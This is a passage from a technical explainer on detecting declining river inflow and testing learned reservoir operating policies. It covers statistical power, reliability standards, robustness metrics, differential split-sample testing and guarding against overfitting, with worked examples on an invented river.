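Suppose again that the invented river's mean annual inflow starts at 1,000 million cubic metres and falls by 5 million a year. After thirty years the mean is down 15 per cent, but the trend explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in annual inflow. δ√n is 0.79, and a one-sided test has a power of about 20 per cent. After sixty years the mean is down 30 per cent and the power is about 72 per cent. With φ at 0.3 and a corrected test, the sixty-year power drops to about 50 per cent. If years are independent, a two-sided test, which many analysts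 use by default, has a power of only 12 per cent after thirty years and 61 per cent after sixty.

Given these figures, a non-significant result should do little to change anyone's mind. Suppose a water agency thinks its river is equally likely to be stable or falling by 5 a year. A thirty-year test will be non-significant 95 per cent of the time if the river is stable and 80 per cent of the time if it is falling, so a non-significant result should lower the agency's probability of decline only from 50 per cent to 46. The same result from sixty years should lower it to about 23 per cent. That is real evidence against a decline, but not enough to dismiss the possibility.

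Reporting only "no significant trend" discards information in the estimated slope. For example, a slope of exactly −5 from the thirty-year record would be far from significant. But that slope is about 1.4 times as likely on the falling river as on the stable one, so it should raise the agency's probability of decline to 58 per cent.

### Years to detection

The same reasoning gives a rule for how long a record must be. To have 80 per cent power, the true slope must be about 2.49 standard errors from zero: 1.65 to reach significance, and 0.84 more so that the estimate gets there four times out of five. The standard error of the slope is close to the noise times √12, divided by n to the power 3/2. Solving for n gives

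years to 80% power ≈ (8.6 × noise / yearly trend)^(2/3)

Noise here is the standard deviation of annual inflow around the trend. The table uses the formula to show how long it takes to detect three rates of decline on the invented river. It then shows the longer detection times under each of the two kinds of persistence, with the standard deviation kept at 300.

| Noise divided by yearly trend | Yearly fall (million cubic metres) | Years needed, independent years | Years needed, φ = 0.3 | Years needed, Hurst coefficient 0.7 |
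|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 64 | 79 | 96 |
| 20 | 15 | 31 | 38 | 41 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 24 | 24 |

A faster decline takes fewer years to detect, but the shorter wait offers planners little reassurance because the river's mean flow has fallen further by then. If years are independent, the mean has fallen by about a third when the test reaches 80 per cent power for the slowest decline in the table, by nearly half for the middle one and by almost 60 per cent for the fastest.

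Reducing the noise helps more than waiting. If annual precipitation explains three-quarters of the variation in inflow, including it in the regression halves the noise to 150 and shortens the wait to detect the slowest decline from 64 years to about 41. Vogel and colleagues argue more generally that better trend models reduce both false alarms and missed trends. However, this regression detects only changes in how much runoff a given amount of rain produces, so it will miss a decline in the rain itself.

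### Changes that hydrologists have already observed

Pooling gauges also reduces noise, but by less than the number of gauges suggests, because neighbouring rivers share their wet and dry years. Averaging ten similar rivers would cut the wait from 64 years to 30 if their flows were independent, but only to about 53 if the correlation between each pair were 0.5.

Gudmundsson and colleagues pooled gauges in this way, by region, because tests at single gauges lack the power to detect weak, widespread changes. Between 1971 and 2020, annual flow rose in the northern high latitudes, parts of central Asia and northern South America. It fell in regions including the Mediterranean, central Europe, the Indian subcontinent, East Asia and southern and eastern Australia. Flow also came earlier in the year in many snowy regions of the Northern Hemisphere. Some of these findings depend on the choice of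 period and gauges. For example, they found increasing flow in northern Europe, where earlier studies taken together indicated no change. Large parts of Africa and Asia have too few up-to-date gauges to assess.

Rivers with little human interference show the climate's effect more clearly. *Our rivers are changing, and river management must follow suit* (ten Brinke, 2026) summarises a study by Patil and colleagues of 812 rivers from which people take or divert no more than 5 per cent of the average flow. Ten Brinke reports that between 1950 and 2022, 104 of these rivers, about one in eight, had their annual flow change by more than 10 per cent and the date by which half of it had passed move by more than 15 days.

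A change that meets the 10 per cent threshold is weak evidence by itself. Over 73 years, a line fitted to the invented river would show a change at least that large about 40 per cent of the time even if the river's mean stayed the same. The shift in timing may be stronger evidence, depending on how much the date varies from year to year. The study also related the changes in flow to changes in precipitation, which makes faulty gauges a less likely cause of the changes in flow. That doesn't explain why the precipitation changed, although ten Brinke attributes it to global warming.

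Recent dry years have attracted more attention than these slow changes. Stockholm University's *Record heat, less water* (2026) reports a study in *Science* that found global river flow fell during the record heat of 2023 and 2024. According to Muser Press' *Global rivers and lakes lost water during record heat in 2023–2024* (2026), discharge was about 5.7 per cent below the 1991–2020 average. That shortfall is large, around 2,000 cubic kilometres a year, but two anomalous years can't establish a trend.

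### Looking for a cause

If a test result is significant, the record has probably changed, and knowing the cause helps predict what will happen next. A diversion will affect the record for as long as it operates, a natural dry spell should end, and a decline due to warming is likely to continue. Each case needs different training data. Slater and colleagues note that the cause of an abrupt change may be apparent, such as a reservoir filling, while gradual changes are harder to attribute because several things usually change at once.

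The evidence for a climate effect is fairly good at the global scale. Gudmundsson and colleagues conclude that natural variability alone cannot explain the observed pattern of trends, which is consistent with climate models that include human emissions. The effect is much less certain for an individual river, because many regions with declining flow have also expanded irrigation, and observations alone can't clearly separate the effect of irrigation from that of climate.

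*Climatic and socioeconomic drivers of changing flood and drought magnitudes in Europe* (Tilloy, Paprotny and colleagues, 2026) uses a hydrological model to separate the effects of climate, land use, water demand and reservoirs between 1951 and 2020. On average, floods grew by 1.5 per cent and droughts eased by 1.3 per cent, but regional changes were large and went in opposite directions. According to a Spanish news report on the study, *El clima ha alterado el 77 % de los ríos de Europa* (2026), climate altered 77 per cent of the river network and human activity 35 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 because both can affect the same stretch of river. Their reliability depends on how well the model represents the effect of each cause on flow. Virkki (2024) argues that global studies have relied too much on modelled hypothetical scenarios, and instead compares observed flow in 3,293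 catchments with data on rain, evaporation, water use and dams. However, an association between dams and lower flow doesn't prove that the dams caused it.

Looking for causes of change is worthwhile even when the test detects no change. ClimateChangePost's *Fresh water resources* notes that water use and land-use change can obscure or even reverse the effect of climate on a river. If farmers upstream have been irrigating less while the climate has been drying, the two effects may have cancelled out in the inflow record. Inflow will begin to fall once the farmers can't reduce irrigation any further.

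### When the test is inconclusive

Vogel and colleagues argue that missing a real trend is often much more costly than raising a false alarm. A false alarm leads society to over-prepare and waste money on infrastructure it doesn't need, while a missed trend leaves it under-prepared. The usual 5 per cent significance level limits only the risk of a false alarm. They suggest that it may be time to reverse the null hypothesis, so that the analyst assumes a trend unless the data reject it.

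Making a trend the null hypothesis does not make a short record more informative. The analyst would have to specify the size of the trend. In about three out of four thirty-year records from a stable version of the invented river, tests would reject neither "no change" nor "a fall of 5 a year". The conclusion would then depend on the analyst's starting assumption. Wrongly assuming a trend also does harm, because a policy trained for that trend will ration water unnecessarily.

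A better answer is to consider the costs directly. *A risk-based approach to flood management decisions in a nonstationary world* (Rosner, Vogel and Kirshen, 2014) combines the results of a trend test with the cost of preparing and the damage preparing would avoid, and compares the options by expected regret. Regret is the gap between how an option performs and the best possible result in the same conditions. Schultz (2014), summarizing the paper, says flood damage from under-preparing often far exceeds the cost of over-investing. That won't be true of every reservoir, so each operator needs to estimate both costs.

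Suppose that ignoring a real decline would cost the invented river's agency $30 million more than preparing for it, and that preparing for a decline that isn't happening would waste $10 million. Preparing has the lower expected regret if the probability of decline is above 10/(10 + 30), or 25 per cent. If the agency initially put that probability at 50 per cent, a non-significant result from thirty years of data would lower it to 46 per cent, and the agency should prepare. A non-significant result from sixty years would lower it to 23 per cent, just below the threshold, and the agency should keep its current policy. If the two costs were equal, the threshold would be 50 per cent and the agency should keep its policy in both cases.

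When the test is inconclusive, the analyst should calculate the range of slopes consistent with the record. For thirty years of data and an estimated slope of −5 a year, the 90 per cent interval runs from about −16 to +6. If the policy would still perform acceptably under the steepest decline in that range, the agency can train it on the corrected record. If not, the agency should set a probability of decline from physics and the regional evidence, update it with the estimated slope, and train for decline if the result exceeds the threshold set by the two costs. Otherwise, the agency can keep the record-based policy, but it should write down the largest decline that the test could not rule out and include it when testing the policy.

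## Setting the standard the policy must meet

An agency should decide what score is good enough before it sees the results, whichever inflows it trains its policy on. The easiest standard is that the new policy must beat the old rule on past data, as the best policy for the Baba hydropower plant did, but this standard is weak. The Baba policy had the advantage of being trained on data from the decade used to test it, while the operators ran the plant without knowing what was coming. A higher average can also hide a rare failure that outweighs all the gains. Even a policy that beats the old rule may be inadequate. On a drying river, for example, the new policy might fail in 40 of 100 possible futures and the old rule in 50.

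A usable standard defines failure, specifies the years it covers, sets a limit on the chance of failure in those years, and lists the futures in which the policy must stay within that limit.

### The chance of failure over the service life

Engineers usually express flood risk as a return period. A river exceeds its 100-year flood once a century on average, which in a stable climate means a 1 per cent chance every year. If the years are also independent, that yearly chance determines the chance of exceeding the same flow over any longer period. But if the yearly chance is rising, a flow that is a 100-year flood when a dam opens might be a 33-year flood thirty years later.

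An analyst can still calculate the average wait for the first failure, but the answer depends on what happens after the structure has gone out of use. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, give the example of a river dike where the typical yearly peak and its spread both grow by 0.2 per cent a year from 2015. A dike that holds back 11.5 metres of water has a 5 per cent chance of flooding at least once by the end of 2064. A designer who ignored the trend would have thought 10.9 metres enough. For the 11.5-metre dike, the average wait for the first flood is 251 years if the trend continues indefinitely and 788 years if it stops in 2064, although the risk during the dike's fifty years of service is the same in both cases.

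Even on an unchanging river, the average wait is a poor guide, because half of all waits for a 100-year flood are shorter than 69 years. Read and Vogel (2015), in *Reliability, return periods, and risk under nonstationarity*, recommend replacing the average wait with reliability, the chance of no failure during the planning period. Other professions already do this. In Oleson (2014), *The '100-year flood' fallacy*, Vogel points to earthquake engineers, who design for shaking with a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in fifty years, and to financial planners, who aim for 95 per cent confidence that a client's savings will last thirty years.

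If p(t) is the chance of failure in year t and the years are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N years is

1 − [1 − p(1)] × [1 − p(2)] × … × [1 − p(N)]

At a constant 1 per cent a year, this gives 26 per cent over thirty years, as before. If the yearly chance rises evenly from 1 per cent in the first year to 3 per cent in the thirtieth, it gives about 45 per cent. The chance of failure is then 12 per cent in the first ten years and 24 per cent in the last ten, so a standard must say which years it covers as well as how many. If an agency reviews its policy every ten years, the relevant service life is those ten years, however long the dam will stand.

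A limit on the total still allows risk to build up towards the end of the period. Rootzén and Katz therefore also propose a measure that limits the chance of failure in the worst single year. In the example above, a limit of 2 per cent in any year would rule out the design from the sixteenth year onwards.

The formula works for independent floods, but water shortages cluster because a dry year leaves the reservoir low for the next one. Multiplying the yearly chances of avoiding failure would therefore overstate the chance of at least one failure, and it would not show how long a failure might last. For a reservoir, the analyst should simulate the whole service period many times and count the share of runs with at least one failure. If 30 of 300 runs fail, the estimate is 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

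That standard error reflects only the limited number of runs. The trend itself is usually much less certain. For daily winter rainfall at Manjimup in Western Australia, Rootzén and Katz put the level with a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded between 2011 and 2060 at 121 millimetres, with a standard error of 36. Even that large error leaves out any doubt about whether the trend is a straight line. An agency that accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure should repeat the calculation with other plausible trends, because a single figure would look far more exact than it is.

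An agency has to choose how much risk to accept, because no calculation can settle it. Brown (2010) writes in *End of reliability* that extra reliability is typically cheap up to a high level and then rapidly becomes expensive. Decision-makers choose a point on this cost curve, and engineers usually treat it as fixed afterward. The choice is worth revisiting when the river changes, because a level of reliability that was cheap to maintain in 1970 may now require a second source of water.

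### Regret, thresholds and worst cases

A policy's chance of failure depends on how likely each scenario is, and an agency's experts may disagree about that. Robustness measures summarise how a policy performs across a set of scenarios, usually without specifying how likely each one is. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compares eleven of these measures, including three that bear directly on approving a policy. Regret is the shortfall from the best attainable score, and analysts often report its largest value in any scenario. A satisficing measure is the share of scenarios in which the policy meets a threshold. A worst-case measure is the policy's lowest score in any scenario.

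These measures can rank even two policies differently. The table compares a bold policy, which keeps deliveries high, with a cautious one, which starts rationing early. The scores are invented. Each score is the delivery in the worst year of the service period, as a percentage of the amount promised.

| Scenario or measure | Best attainable | Bold policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean inflow stays at 1,000 | 100 | 98 | 88 |
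| Mean falls by 2.5 a year | 95 | 90 | 85 |
| Mean falls by 5 a year | 88 | 78 | 82 |
| Mean falls by 10 a year | 65 | 56 | 60 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Scenarios scoring 80 or more | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Worst score | 65 | 56 | 60 |

The bold policy has the smaller maximum regret, because the cautious one rations water heavily even when the river isn't drying. The cautious policy does better on the other two measures. But if the threshold were 90 instead of 80, the bold policy would still pass in two scenarios and the cautious one would pass in none. The threshold may therefore determine which policy is chosen, which is a good reason to set it before anyone has seen the scores.

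McPhail and colleagues recommend using thresholds for hard requirements, such as a city's need for water, and regret where over-investment is also a concern. Worst-case scores suit people who are very averse to risk, usually because failure would be severe. For a reservoir, it seems sensible to reject any policy that misses the threshold for essential supply too often, then use regret to choose among the rest.

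The choice of measure matters more for some systems than for others. McPhail and colleagues ranked pairs of options by worst-case score and by largest regret. The two measures agreed on 98 per cent of pairs for flood control at Lake Como in Italy, but on only 46 per cent for water supply in southern Adelaide, Australia. Many of the Adelaide options had zero reliability in their worst scenario, which is a useful warning but meant that the worst-case score could not rank them against each other.

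Regret and the share of scenarios in which a policy succeeds can both mislead. McPhail and colleagues measure regret against the best of the options being compared, so a poor policy can have little regret if its rivals are also poor. Measuring regret against the best attainable score, as in the table, avoids this. Success in 3 of 4 scenarios does not mean a 75 per cent chance of success. Herman and colleagues point out that any comparison across a set of scenarios weights them, even if the analyst doesn't state the weights. Adding three more fast-drying scenarios to the table would cut the cautious policy's share from three in four to three in seven, although the policy and the river would be the same.

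An agency should also set a separate target for each of its aims, because making a policy more robust for one can worsen its results for another. In *An explicit robust optimization framework for multipurpose cascade reservoir operation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for robust policies for two reservoirs on China's Hanjiang River under four definitions of robustness. Under most of the definitions, the policies that gave steadier hydropower and water diversion also altered the river's natural flow significantly more.

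### The policy, the current rule and perfect foresight

A policy that misses its target may be badly trained, or the target may be out of reach. To tell these cases apart, Herman and colleagues propose comparing the target with three scores in each test scenario: the policy's own score, a baseline and a perfect-foresight benchmark. The baseline is the result of taking no new action, which for an existing reservoir means keeping the current rule. The benchmark comes from optimising the actions available to the policy for that one scenario, as if the operator knew every future inflow. Real operators don't have this knowledge, but the benchmark gives the best score that any policy limited to those actions could achieve.

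If the baseline meets the target, the agency does not need to adapt. A new policy might still earn more money, but the agency can weigh that gain against the risk of replacing a rule its operators understand.

If a policy with perfect foresight still misses the target, the available actions are too limited and need widening. This happens to the invented river once its mean inflow falls to 850 million cubic metres a year, because the agency has promised 900 million. By the mass balance, releasing the promised amount would drain the lake by 50 million a year on average, so 500 million of usable storage would last about ten years. No policy can deliver 900 million a year indefinitely, so retraining can't help. A larger dam would only postpone the shortage, so the agency has to find more water or promise less.

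The same benchmark shows whether a threshold is realistic. If a policy with perfect foresight meets the target in only 70 of 100 scenarios, no operating policy can satisfy a regulator who requires success in 90.

Sometimes perfect foresight meets the target but the policy misses it even in the scenarios used for training. Herman and colleagues attribute this to a lack of information and suggest better indicators. For example, a policy that uses only lake level and date might improve if it also used snowpack. But a policy with too simple a form, or a search that stopped too early, would produce the same pattern of scores, and trying a more flexible policy and a longer search is cheaper than installing snow gauges. Some of the gap between the policy and perfect foresight will remain because no indicator reveals the next thirty years of weather.

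A policy that meets the target in training but misses it in new scenarios is overfitted to the particular droughts and floods in its training set. The remedy is to train it on more scenarios, especially ones with extreme events. Simplifying the policy may also help, because policies with more parameters need more training data.

The policy passes if it meets the target in the new scenarios, but it could still do worse than the current rule in some of them. Herman and colleagues assume in their scheme that it won't, but they acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed, so the analyst should check. They also suggest comparing the policy's actions with those chosen under perfect foresight, particularly when the policy scores badly. If the foresight solution starts rationing two years before the policy does, the analyst knows where to look for the missing information. The same diagnoses are useful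 later, when an alarm goes off in operation.

### More of the same futures, or different ones

The meaning of a pass depends on where the new scenarios came from. Herman and colleagues distinguish validation, which uses more scenarios generated under the training assumptions, from robustness testing, which changes those assumptions, for example by using a different trend, demand or simulator.

Suppose the invented agency trains its policy on 100 inflow sequences with the same mean and standard deviation as its sixty-year record. Testing the policy on another 1,000 sequences from the same generator would show whether it had overfitted the first 100. But the record's mean has a standard error of 39, so the true mean could easily be 950 instead of 1,000. All 1,100 sequences would share any error in the record's mean, and generating more would not reduce it.

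The studies reviewed by Herman and colleagues include both kinds of test. Zeff and colleagues trained on 100 synthetic dry scenarios and tested on 1,000 produced under the same assumptions. Paton and colleagues trained on ten rainfall scenarios and tested on 252 that covered a broader range of climate and demand. About half the reviewed studies had no separate test, although a few of those built robustness into the search.

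The Hanjiang study illustrates why the assumptions need testing. He and colleagues trained their policies on 300 synthetic thirty-year sequences and found that performance stayed stable on flows left out of the search. They generated the training sequences as stationary because a Mann-Kendall test had found no significant trend in the inflow record from 1991 to 2020. Relative to their mean, those inflows vary about as much as the invented river's, where such a test on a thirty-year record would usually miss a slow decline. The stable performance eases concern about overfitting, but finding out how the policies would cope with a decline that the test had missed would require sequences with falling inflow.

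An agency can reasonably require a policy to meet the full target in the futures it considers likely and a lower minimum in harsher ones. Herman and colleagues warn that the most robust policy is likely to be expensive, and they use robustness tests mainly to learn which assumptions matter.

For the invented river, the agency might define failure as delivering less than 80 per cent of the promised 900 million cubic metres in a year. The chance of failure must be no more than 2 per cent in any single year, and the chance of at least one failure over the next ten years must be no more than 10 per cent, whether the mean stays at 1,000 or falls by 5 a year. If it falls by 16 a year, about the steepest fall that a thirty-year record could not rule out, the policy may fail more often, but in 95 per cent of sequences it must still deliver the 450 million that households need every year. In all three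 cases, the policy must also do at least as well as the current rule. If any of these limits could not be met even with perfect foresight, the agency should change its promise or its sources of water before anyone spends more time on the policy.

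## Testing on held-back years that differ from the training years

Once an agency has set its limits, it can first test the policy on its existing record by leaving some years out of training and simulating the policy on them. The result depends heavily on which years it leaves out. Choosing them at random is simplest, but it overstates how well most policies perform.

### Why a random split flatters a policy

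Except during floods, a river's flow changes slowly from day to day. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.95, and an analyst holds back a random 30 per cent of days to test a flow model. About 91 per cent of the test days will have a training day just before or after them. A model that only copied the flow from that neighbouring day would account for 90 per cent of the variance on those days, but it would contain nothing about rain, soil or snow and would be useless for predicting next year's flow.

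Holding back whole years removes most of this problem. A reservoir policy needs unbroken test periods anyway, because each day's release affects the next day's storage. But years picked at random still come from the same climate as the training years. Suppose, as before, that the invented river's mean annual flow fell by 5 million cubic metres a year throughout its sixty-year record. If the analyst splits the years in half at random, both halves will average about 1,000 million. If the decline continues, the next thirty years will average about 775 million. The test years would therefore average about 225 million cubic metres more than the years the policy has to manage.

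Splitting the same record by date gives a first half averaging 1,075 million and a second half averaging 925 million. Training the policy on the first half and testing it on the second at least shows how it performs when the river is drier.

### Matching the test to the task

Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a set of tests for models that estimate river flow from rainfall. The tests are meant to try a model in conditions as close as possible to those of its intended use, so more demanding uses require harder tests.

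The split-sample test is enough for a model that will be used in an unchanged climate. The analyst fits the model on one part of the record, compares its output with the observed flow in the other part, then swaps the parts and repeats the test. If the model is meant for a river without a gauge, the analyst fits it on one neighbouring catchment and tests it on another.

A model meant for a different climate needs the differential split-sample test, which divides the record into two parts chosen to differ in climate. If the future is expected to be drier, the analyst fits the model on wet years and evaluates it on dry years, and does the reverse for a wetter future. The most demanding test evaluates the model in a different catchment as well as a different climate.

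Klemeš considered complete success in these tests necessary but not sufficient. Both kinds of split apply directly to reservoir policies, but testing in a neighbouring catchment does not, because a policy is fitted to the size of one dam and the demands of its users.

### From wet years to dry years

Coron, Andréassian, Perrin and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, ran the differential test on a large scale, using three models and 216 catchments in southeast Australia. They slid a ten-year window along each record, fitted each model on every window, and tested it on the windows that didn't overlap. A forty-year record has 31 such windows, which make 462 pairs of fitting and test periods. These tests show how the error changes as the two climates differ more, but they are far from independent, since forty years hold only four separate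 decades.

All three models overestimated average runoff when the fitting period was wetter than the test period, and underestimated it when the fitting period was drier. For a reservoir on a drying river, overestimation is the dangerous error, because the simulated reservoir refills with water that the real one would never receive.

*Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions* (Fowler, Peel and colleagues, 2016) reviews several attempts to find how much conditions can change before a model becomes unreliable. Vaze and colleagues tested four models on 61 Australian catchments and got generally acceptable results as long as rainfall was no more than 15 per cent below or 20 per cent above its level in the fitting period. Chiew and colleagues found long-term biases of 30 to 40 per cent in some cases.

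The difference between wet-to-dry and dry-to-wet transfer is less settled. *Pathologies of hydrological models used in changing climatic conditions* (Coron, Andréassian and colleagues, 2011) reports that Vaze's models performed worse when moved from wet or average years to dry ones than the other way round. But a study of one South Korean basin suggested the opposite. Niel and colleagues studied 17 African catchments where rain and runoff had declined significantly, and found stable parameters in about two-thirds of them. These mixed results are a reason for agencies to run the test on their own river instead of assuming that Vaze's Australian result applies.

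A drop in score on the dry years can also occur because models nearly always do worse on years they were not fitted to. Broderick, Matthews and colleagues (2016), in *Transferability of hydrological models and ensemble averaging methods between contrasting climatic periods*, separated this effect from that of the climate in 37 Irish catchments. They held back two periods, a control period with a climate like that of the training years and a test period with the opposite climate. The difference between the control and test scores measures the effect of the climate. How well the models transferred depended on the catchment, the kind of climate contrast and the measure of error.

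### Is the model at fault, or the fitting?

Fowler and colleagues objected to the conclusions hydrologists drew from these failures. When a model fitted on wet years fails on dry ones, the test rules out only one set of parameters, and the same equations with other parameters might have worked in both periods.

To find out how often this happens, they applied five models to each of 86 Australian catchments, for a total of 430 cases. In each catchment, the test period was the seven consecutive years with the lowest streamflow on record, and every other year was available for fitting. In over a quarter of the catchments, average flow in the test period was more than 70 per cent lower than in the other years. They scored the models by Kling-Gupta efficiency, which combines the correlation between simulated and observed flow with the errors in the simulated mean and spread, and equals 1 for a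 perfect simulation.

They first ran the ordinary differential test, then used an evolutionary search to map the trade-off between scores in the two periods and look for parameters that scored well in both. On the Rocky River in South Australia, one model fitted to the non-dry years scored 0.84 on those years but only 0.58 on the dry ones. The search found parameters for the same model that scored above 0.8 in both periods.

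The table gives the outcomes when a model needed at least 0.7 in both periods to pass, and when it needed 0.8.

| Outcome | Cases at 0.7 | Cases at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the ordinary test | 148 | 83 |
| Failed, but adequate parameters existed | 155 | 120 |
| Failed, and the search found no adequate parameters | 127 | 227 |

The fitting method caused 155 of 282 failures (55 per cent) at the lower standard and 120 of 347 (35 per cent) at the higher standard.

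This is good evidence against discarding a model's equations after one failed test, but a much weaker defence of the fitted models. The search could find adequate parameters only because it used data from the dry years, and an analyst preparing for a future drought has no data from that drought. Fowler and colleagues do not recommend their search as a way of fitting models. They also accept that a failed test is adequate grounds for rejecting a particular combination of model and fitting method, which is what an agency approves when it approves a model for use.

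In 12 catchments, none of the five models could reach 0.7 in both periods. These tended to be drier places where the drought had cut flow more severely, which is where failures matter most. Some of these failures may reflect errors in the data. Even parameters that scored well in both periods could have a bias that drifted over the decades.

A failure due to fitting may be fixable without a new model. Fowler and colleagues cite work on a German catchment by Hartmann and Bárdossy, who scored their model on annual as well as daily flows and cut the error in annual flow from 30 per cent to 10. When a policy fails on dry years, the analyst can check whether fitting is the cause by refitting it with those years included. If it then does well on both the dry years and the original training years, its form is flexible enough and the training needs to change. After this refitting, the dry years can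 no longer serve as a test.

### Policies that learn the order of events

Unlike a flow model, a policy can overfit to the order in which wet and dry years arrive, because that order affects its score. Suppose the reservoir on the invented river has 500 million cubic metres of usable storage and starts full, with 900 million promised each year. Inflows over the five years on record are 700, 800, 700, 1,500 and 700 million, in that order. A policy that always delivers the full 900 million empties the reservoir by the end of the third year, just before the wet year refills it. It never misses a delivery, so a policy that rationed water would score worse in training.

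If the last two years are swapped, the lake is empty when the fourth year brings only 700 million, and the agency delivers 78 per cent of what it promised, which is a failure under the 80 per cent limit set earlier. Delivering 850 million in each of the first four years would have avoided this failure. The inflows have the same mean and spread in both cases, but the bold policy depended on a high inflow that happened to come in year four.

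Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider (2020) studied this problem at Folsom Reservoir in *Bootstrap Aggregation and Cross-Validation Methods to Reduce Overfitting in Reservoir Control Policy Search*. Their policies were binary trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about conditions such as storage. The researchers generated daily flow sequences by resampling, based on a reconstruction of inflows from before modern measurements, and tried two remedies from machine learning.

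In cross-validation, the analyst trains policies on some sequences and selects among them by their scores on others. This penalises a policy that did well only because of a lucky order of events. In bootstrap aggregation, or bagging, the analyst trains many policies on different resampled sequences and combines their decisions. Each policy picks up quirks of its own sequence, and combining the decisions partly cancels these quirks.

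Selecting policies by validation, together with certain ways of combining them, improved water supply and reduced flood risk on unseen sequences without extra computing. Not every way of combining policies helps, so averaging them is not dependable by itself. Neither selecting nor combining policies can correct an error that every sequence shares, such as a mean that is too high.

A test on real floods shows the danger more clearly. Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*, trained forecast-based policies for 14 California reservoirs on data from 2013 to 2023. When trained on all the years, no policy released more than the safe maximum. They then retrained the policies, leaving out one year at a time and testing on it.

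Average storage changed by less than 2 per cent at 13 of the 14 reservoirs, so average performance alone would have raised no concern. But three of the reservoirs now exceeded their safe release. Pine Flat did so on 12 days and Pardee on 7, all in the wet year of 2017, and Exchequer did so on one day in 2023. At Pardee, the policy had to empty space after one large flood before another arrived less than two weeks later, and its training years contained nothing comparable. These policies had only three adjustable numbers per reservoir, which suggests that keeping a policy simple gives limited protection when the training data lack a large flood.

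Taylor and colleagues then limited how much extra water a policy could store if the floods in its training years were small compared with those of 1994 to 2013. This eliminated the unsafe releases and reduced average storage by about 4 per cent. The rule is sensible and the loss of storage is small, but they tested it on the same years in which they had found the problem, so it still needs a trial on other floods.

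Later work at Lake Oroville was more encouraging. Taylor and colleagues found that leaving the largest historical flood out of training did not harm one type of policy if they set a weight in its objective low enough. Lower weights make the policy more averse to flood risk, according to *Comparing the Robustness of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies* (2026), a notice from CW3E, a research centre on western US weather and water. A cautious objective can apparently make up for some of the missing data.

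### A protocol for a learned policy

The agency should choose its test blocks by climate before training starts. For the invented river, it could calculate the average inflow of every seven-year run and hold back the driest run, the wettest run and one near the average. The average block serves as the control, as in the Irish study. Seven years is long enough for a full lake of 500 million cubic metres to run down in a drought. A flood-control policy also needs a test block containing the largest floods, which may not fall in the wettest seven years. Where snow matters, the agency should add a block with unusually early runoff. *Combining split-sample testing and HMM to assess hydrological models* (Guilpart and colleagues, 2021) helps define contrasting periods with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring unseen wet and dry regimes.

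Each block needs a gap on either side that the agency uses for neither training nor testing. With a two-year gap, the nearest training year is three years away. If φ is 0.3, the correlation between inflows three years apart is only about 0.03. With long-term persistence and a Hurst coefficient of 0.7, it is about 0.15, and about 0.07 at ten years, so a gap reduces the dependence without removing it. The lake also carries water from one year to the next, so the analyst should run each test block from a full, a half-full and a nearly empty lake, because a single convenient starting level could determine the result.

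Holding out three seven-year blocks, with a two-year gap on both sides of each, removes 33 years from a 60-year record and leaves 27 for training. Holding out one block at a time leaves 49, but requires a separate training run for each block. Each run produces a different policy, so the scores measure how well the training method copes with unfamiliar years, rather than how well one particular policy does. If the agency then trains its final policy on the whole record, as hydrologists commonly do with their models, no held-back years remain to test that policy.

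The agency should report each block separately, giving the lowest annual delivery, the largest release and the number of failures, alongside the same figures for the current rule and for perfect foresight. The current rule may have an unfair advantage if engineers designed it from a record that included the test years. One block without failures is only modest evidence that a policy is reliable. If a policy had a 10 per cent chance of failure each year, and the years were independent, it would still have a 48 per cent chance of getting through seven years without a failure.

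The analyst should tune the policy on a separate set of validation years, not on the test years. Tuning includes choosing the policy's form, the weights in its objective and when to stop the search. If an analyst tries twenty equally good policies on a test block and their scores differ only by luck, the best score will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above that policy's true level. Arsenault (2018) kept validation and test years separate in a study of model fitting in three North American catchments, with 1 to 16 years for fitting, other years for validation and a further eight years for the test.

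The test years can also get into training indirectly. An inflow generator fitted to the whole record will reproduce the drought that the agency meant to hold back, and so will a demand curve averaged over all the years. The analyst has to refit both without the test block. The simplest safeguard is for someone outside the training team to keep the test years and run the policy on them once. If the policy fails and the team revises it, that block has become validation data. Most records contain only one drought that severe, so the agency can't count on having a second test.

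### Conditions the record does not contain

Past records sometimes include conditions severe enough to make them a fair guide to the future. In the Australian catchments, the median fall in flow during the driest seven years was about 55 per cent. Fowler and colleagues note that projections for the region mostly stayed within that range, but assumed only 0.9°C of warming.

Other records are less useful. In sixty years of the invented river with no trend, the driest seven-year run would typically average about 800 million cubic metres a year. If the mean then fell by 5 million a year, after forty years an average year would be that dry. If the river stayed at this new mean for another sixty years, its driest seven-year run would typically average about 600 million, and no test block from the old record would be that dry. The old drought was also temporary, so the lake could refill afterwards.

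Processes that had no noticeable effect in the past are even harder to test. In their 2011 review, Coron and colleagues give the example of groundwater exchange between catchments, which may noticeably affect a river only during a very long drought. If the record contains no drought that long, the analyst can't fit that part of the model properly, and a test on the driest available years won't reveal the error.

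## Checking the model of the river used for testing

When an agency has no past years severe enough to test a policy on, it has to use simulated ones, and the test is only as reliable as the simulator. The agency should check the simulator before relying on any test score.

### From emissions to the lake

A simulated future for a reservoir usually comes from a chain of models. An emissions scenario sets how much greenhouse gas enters the atmosphere. A global climate model simulates the resulting weather on a grid with cells 100 to 200 kilometres wide. Analysts then downscale that weather to the size of a catchment and correct its biases against past observations. A runoff model converts the local rain and temperature into river flow, and a reservoir model applies the mass balance, the demand and the policy.

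Runoff projections can vary widely. In *Victoria's water resources under a changing climate* (2025), the Australian state's environment and water department, DEECA, projects that Victoria's average runoff will fall about 25 per cent by 2060 under high emissions, compared with 1976 to 2005. Individual projections range from little change to a fall of more than 40 per cent, mainly because the climate models project different amounts of rain.

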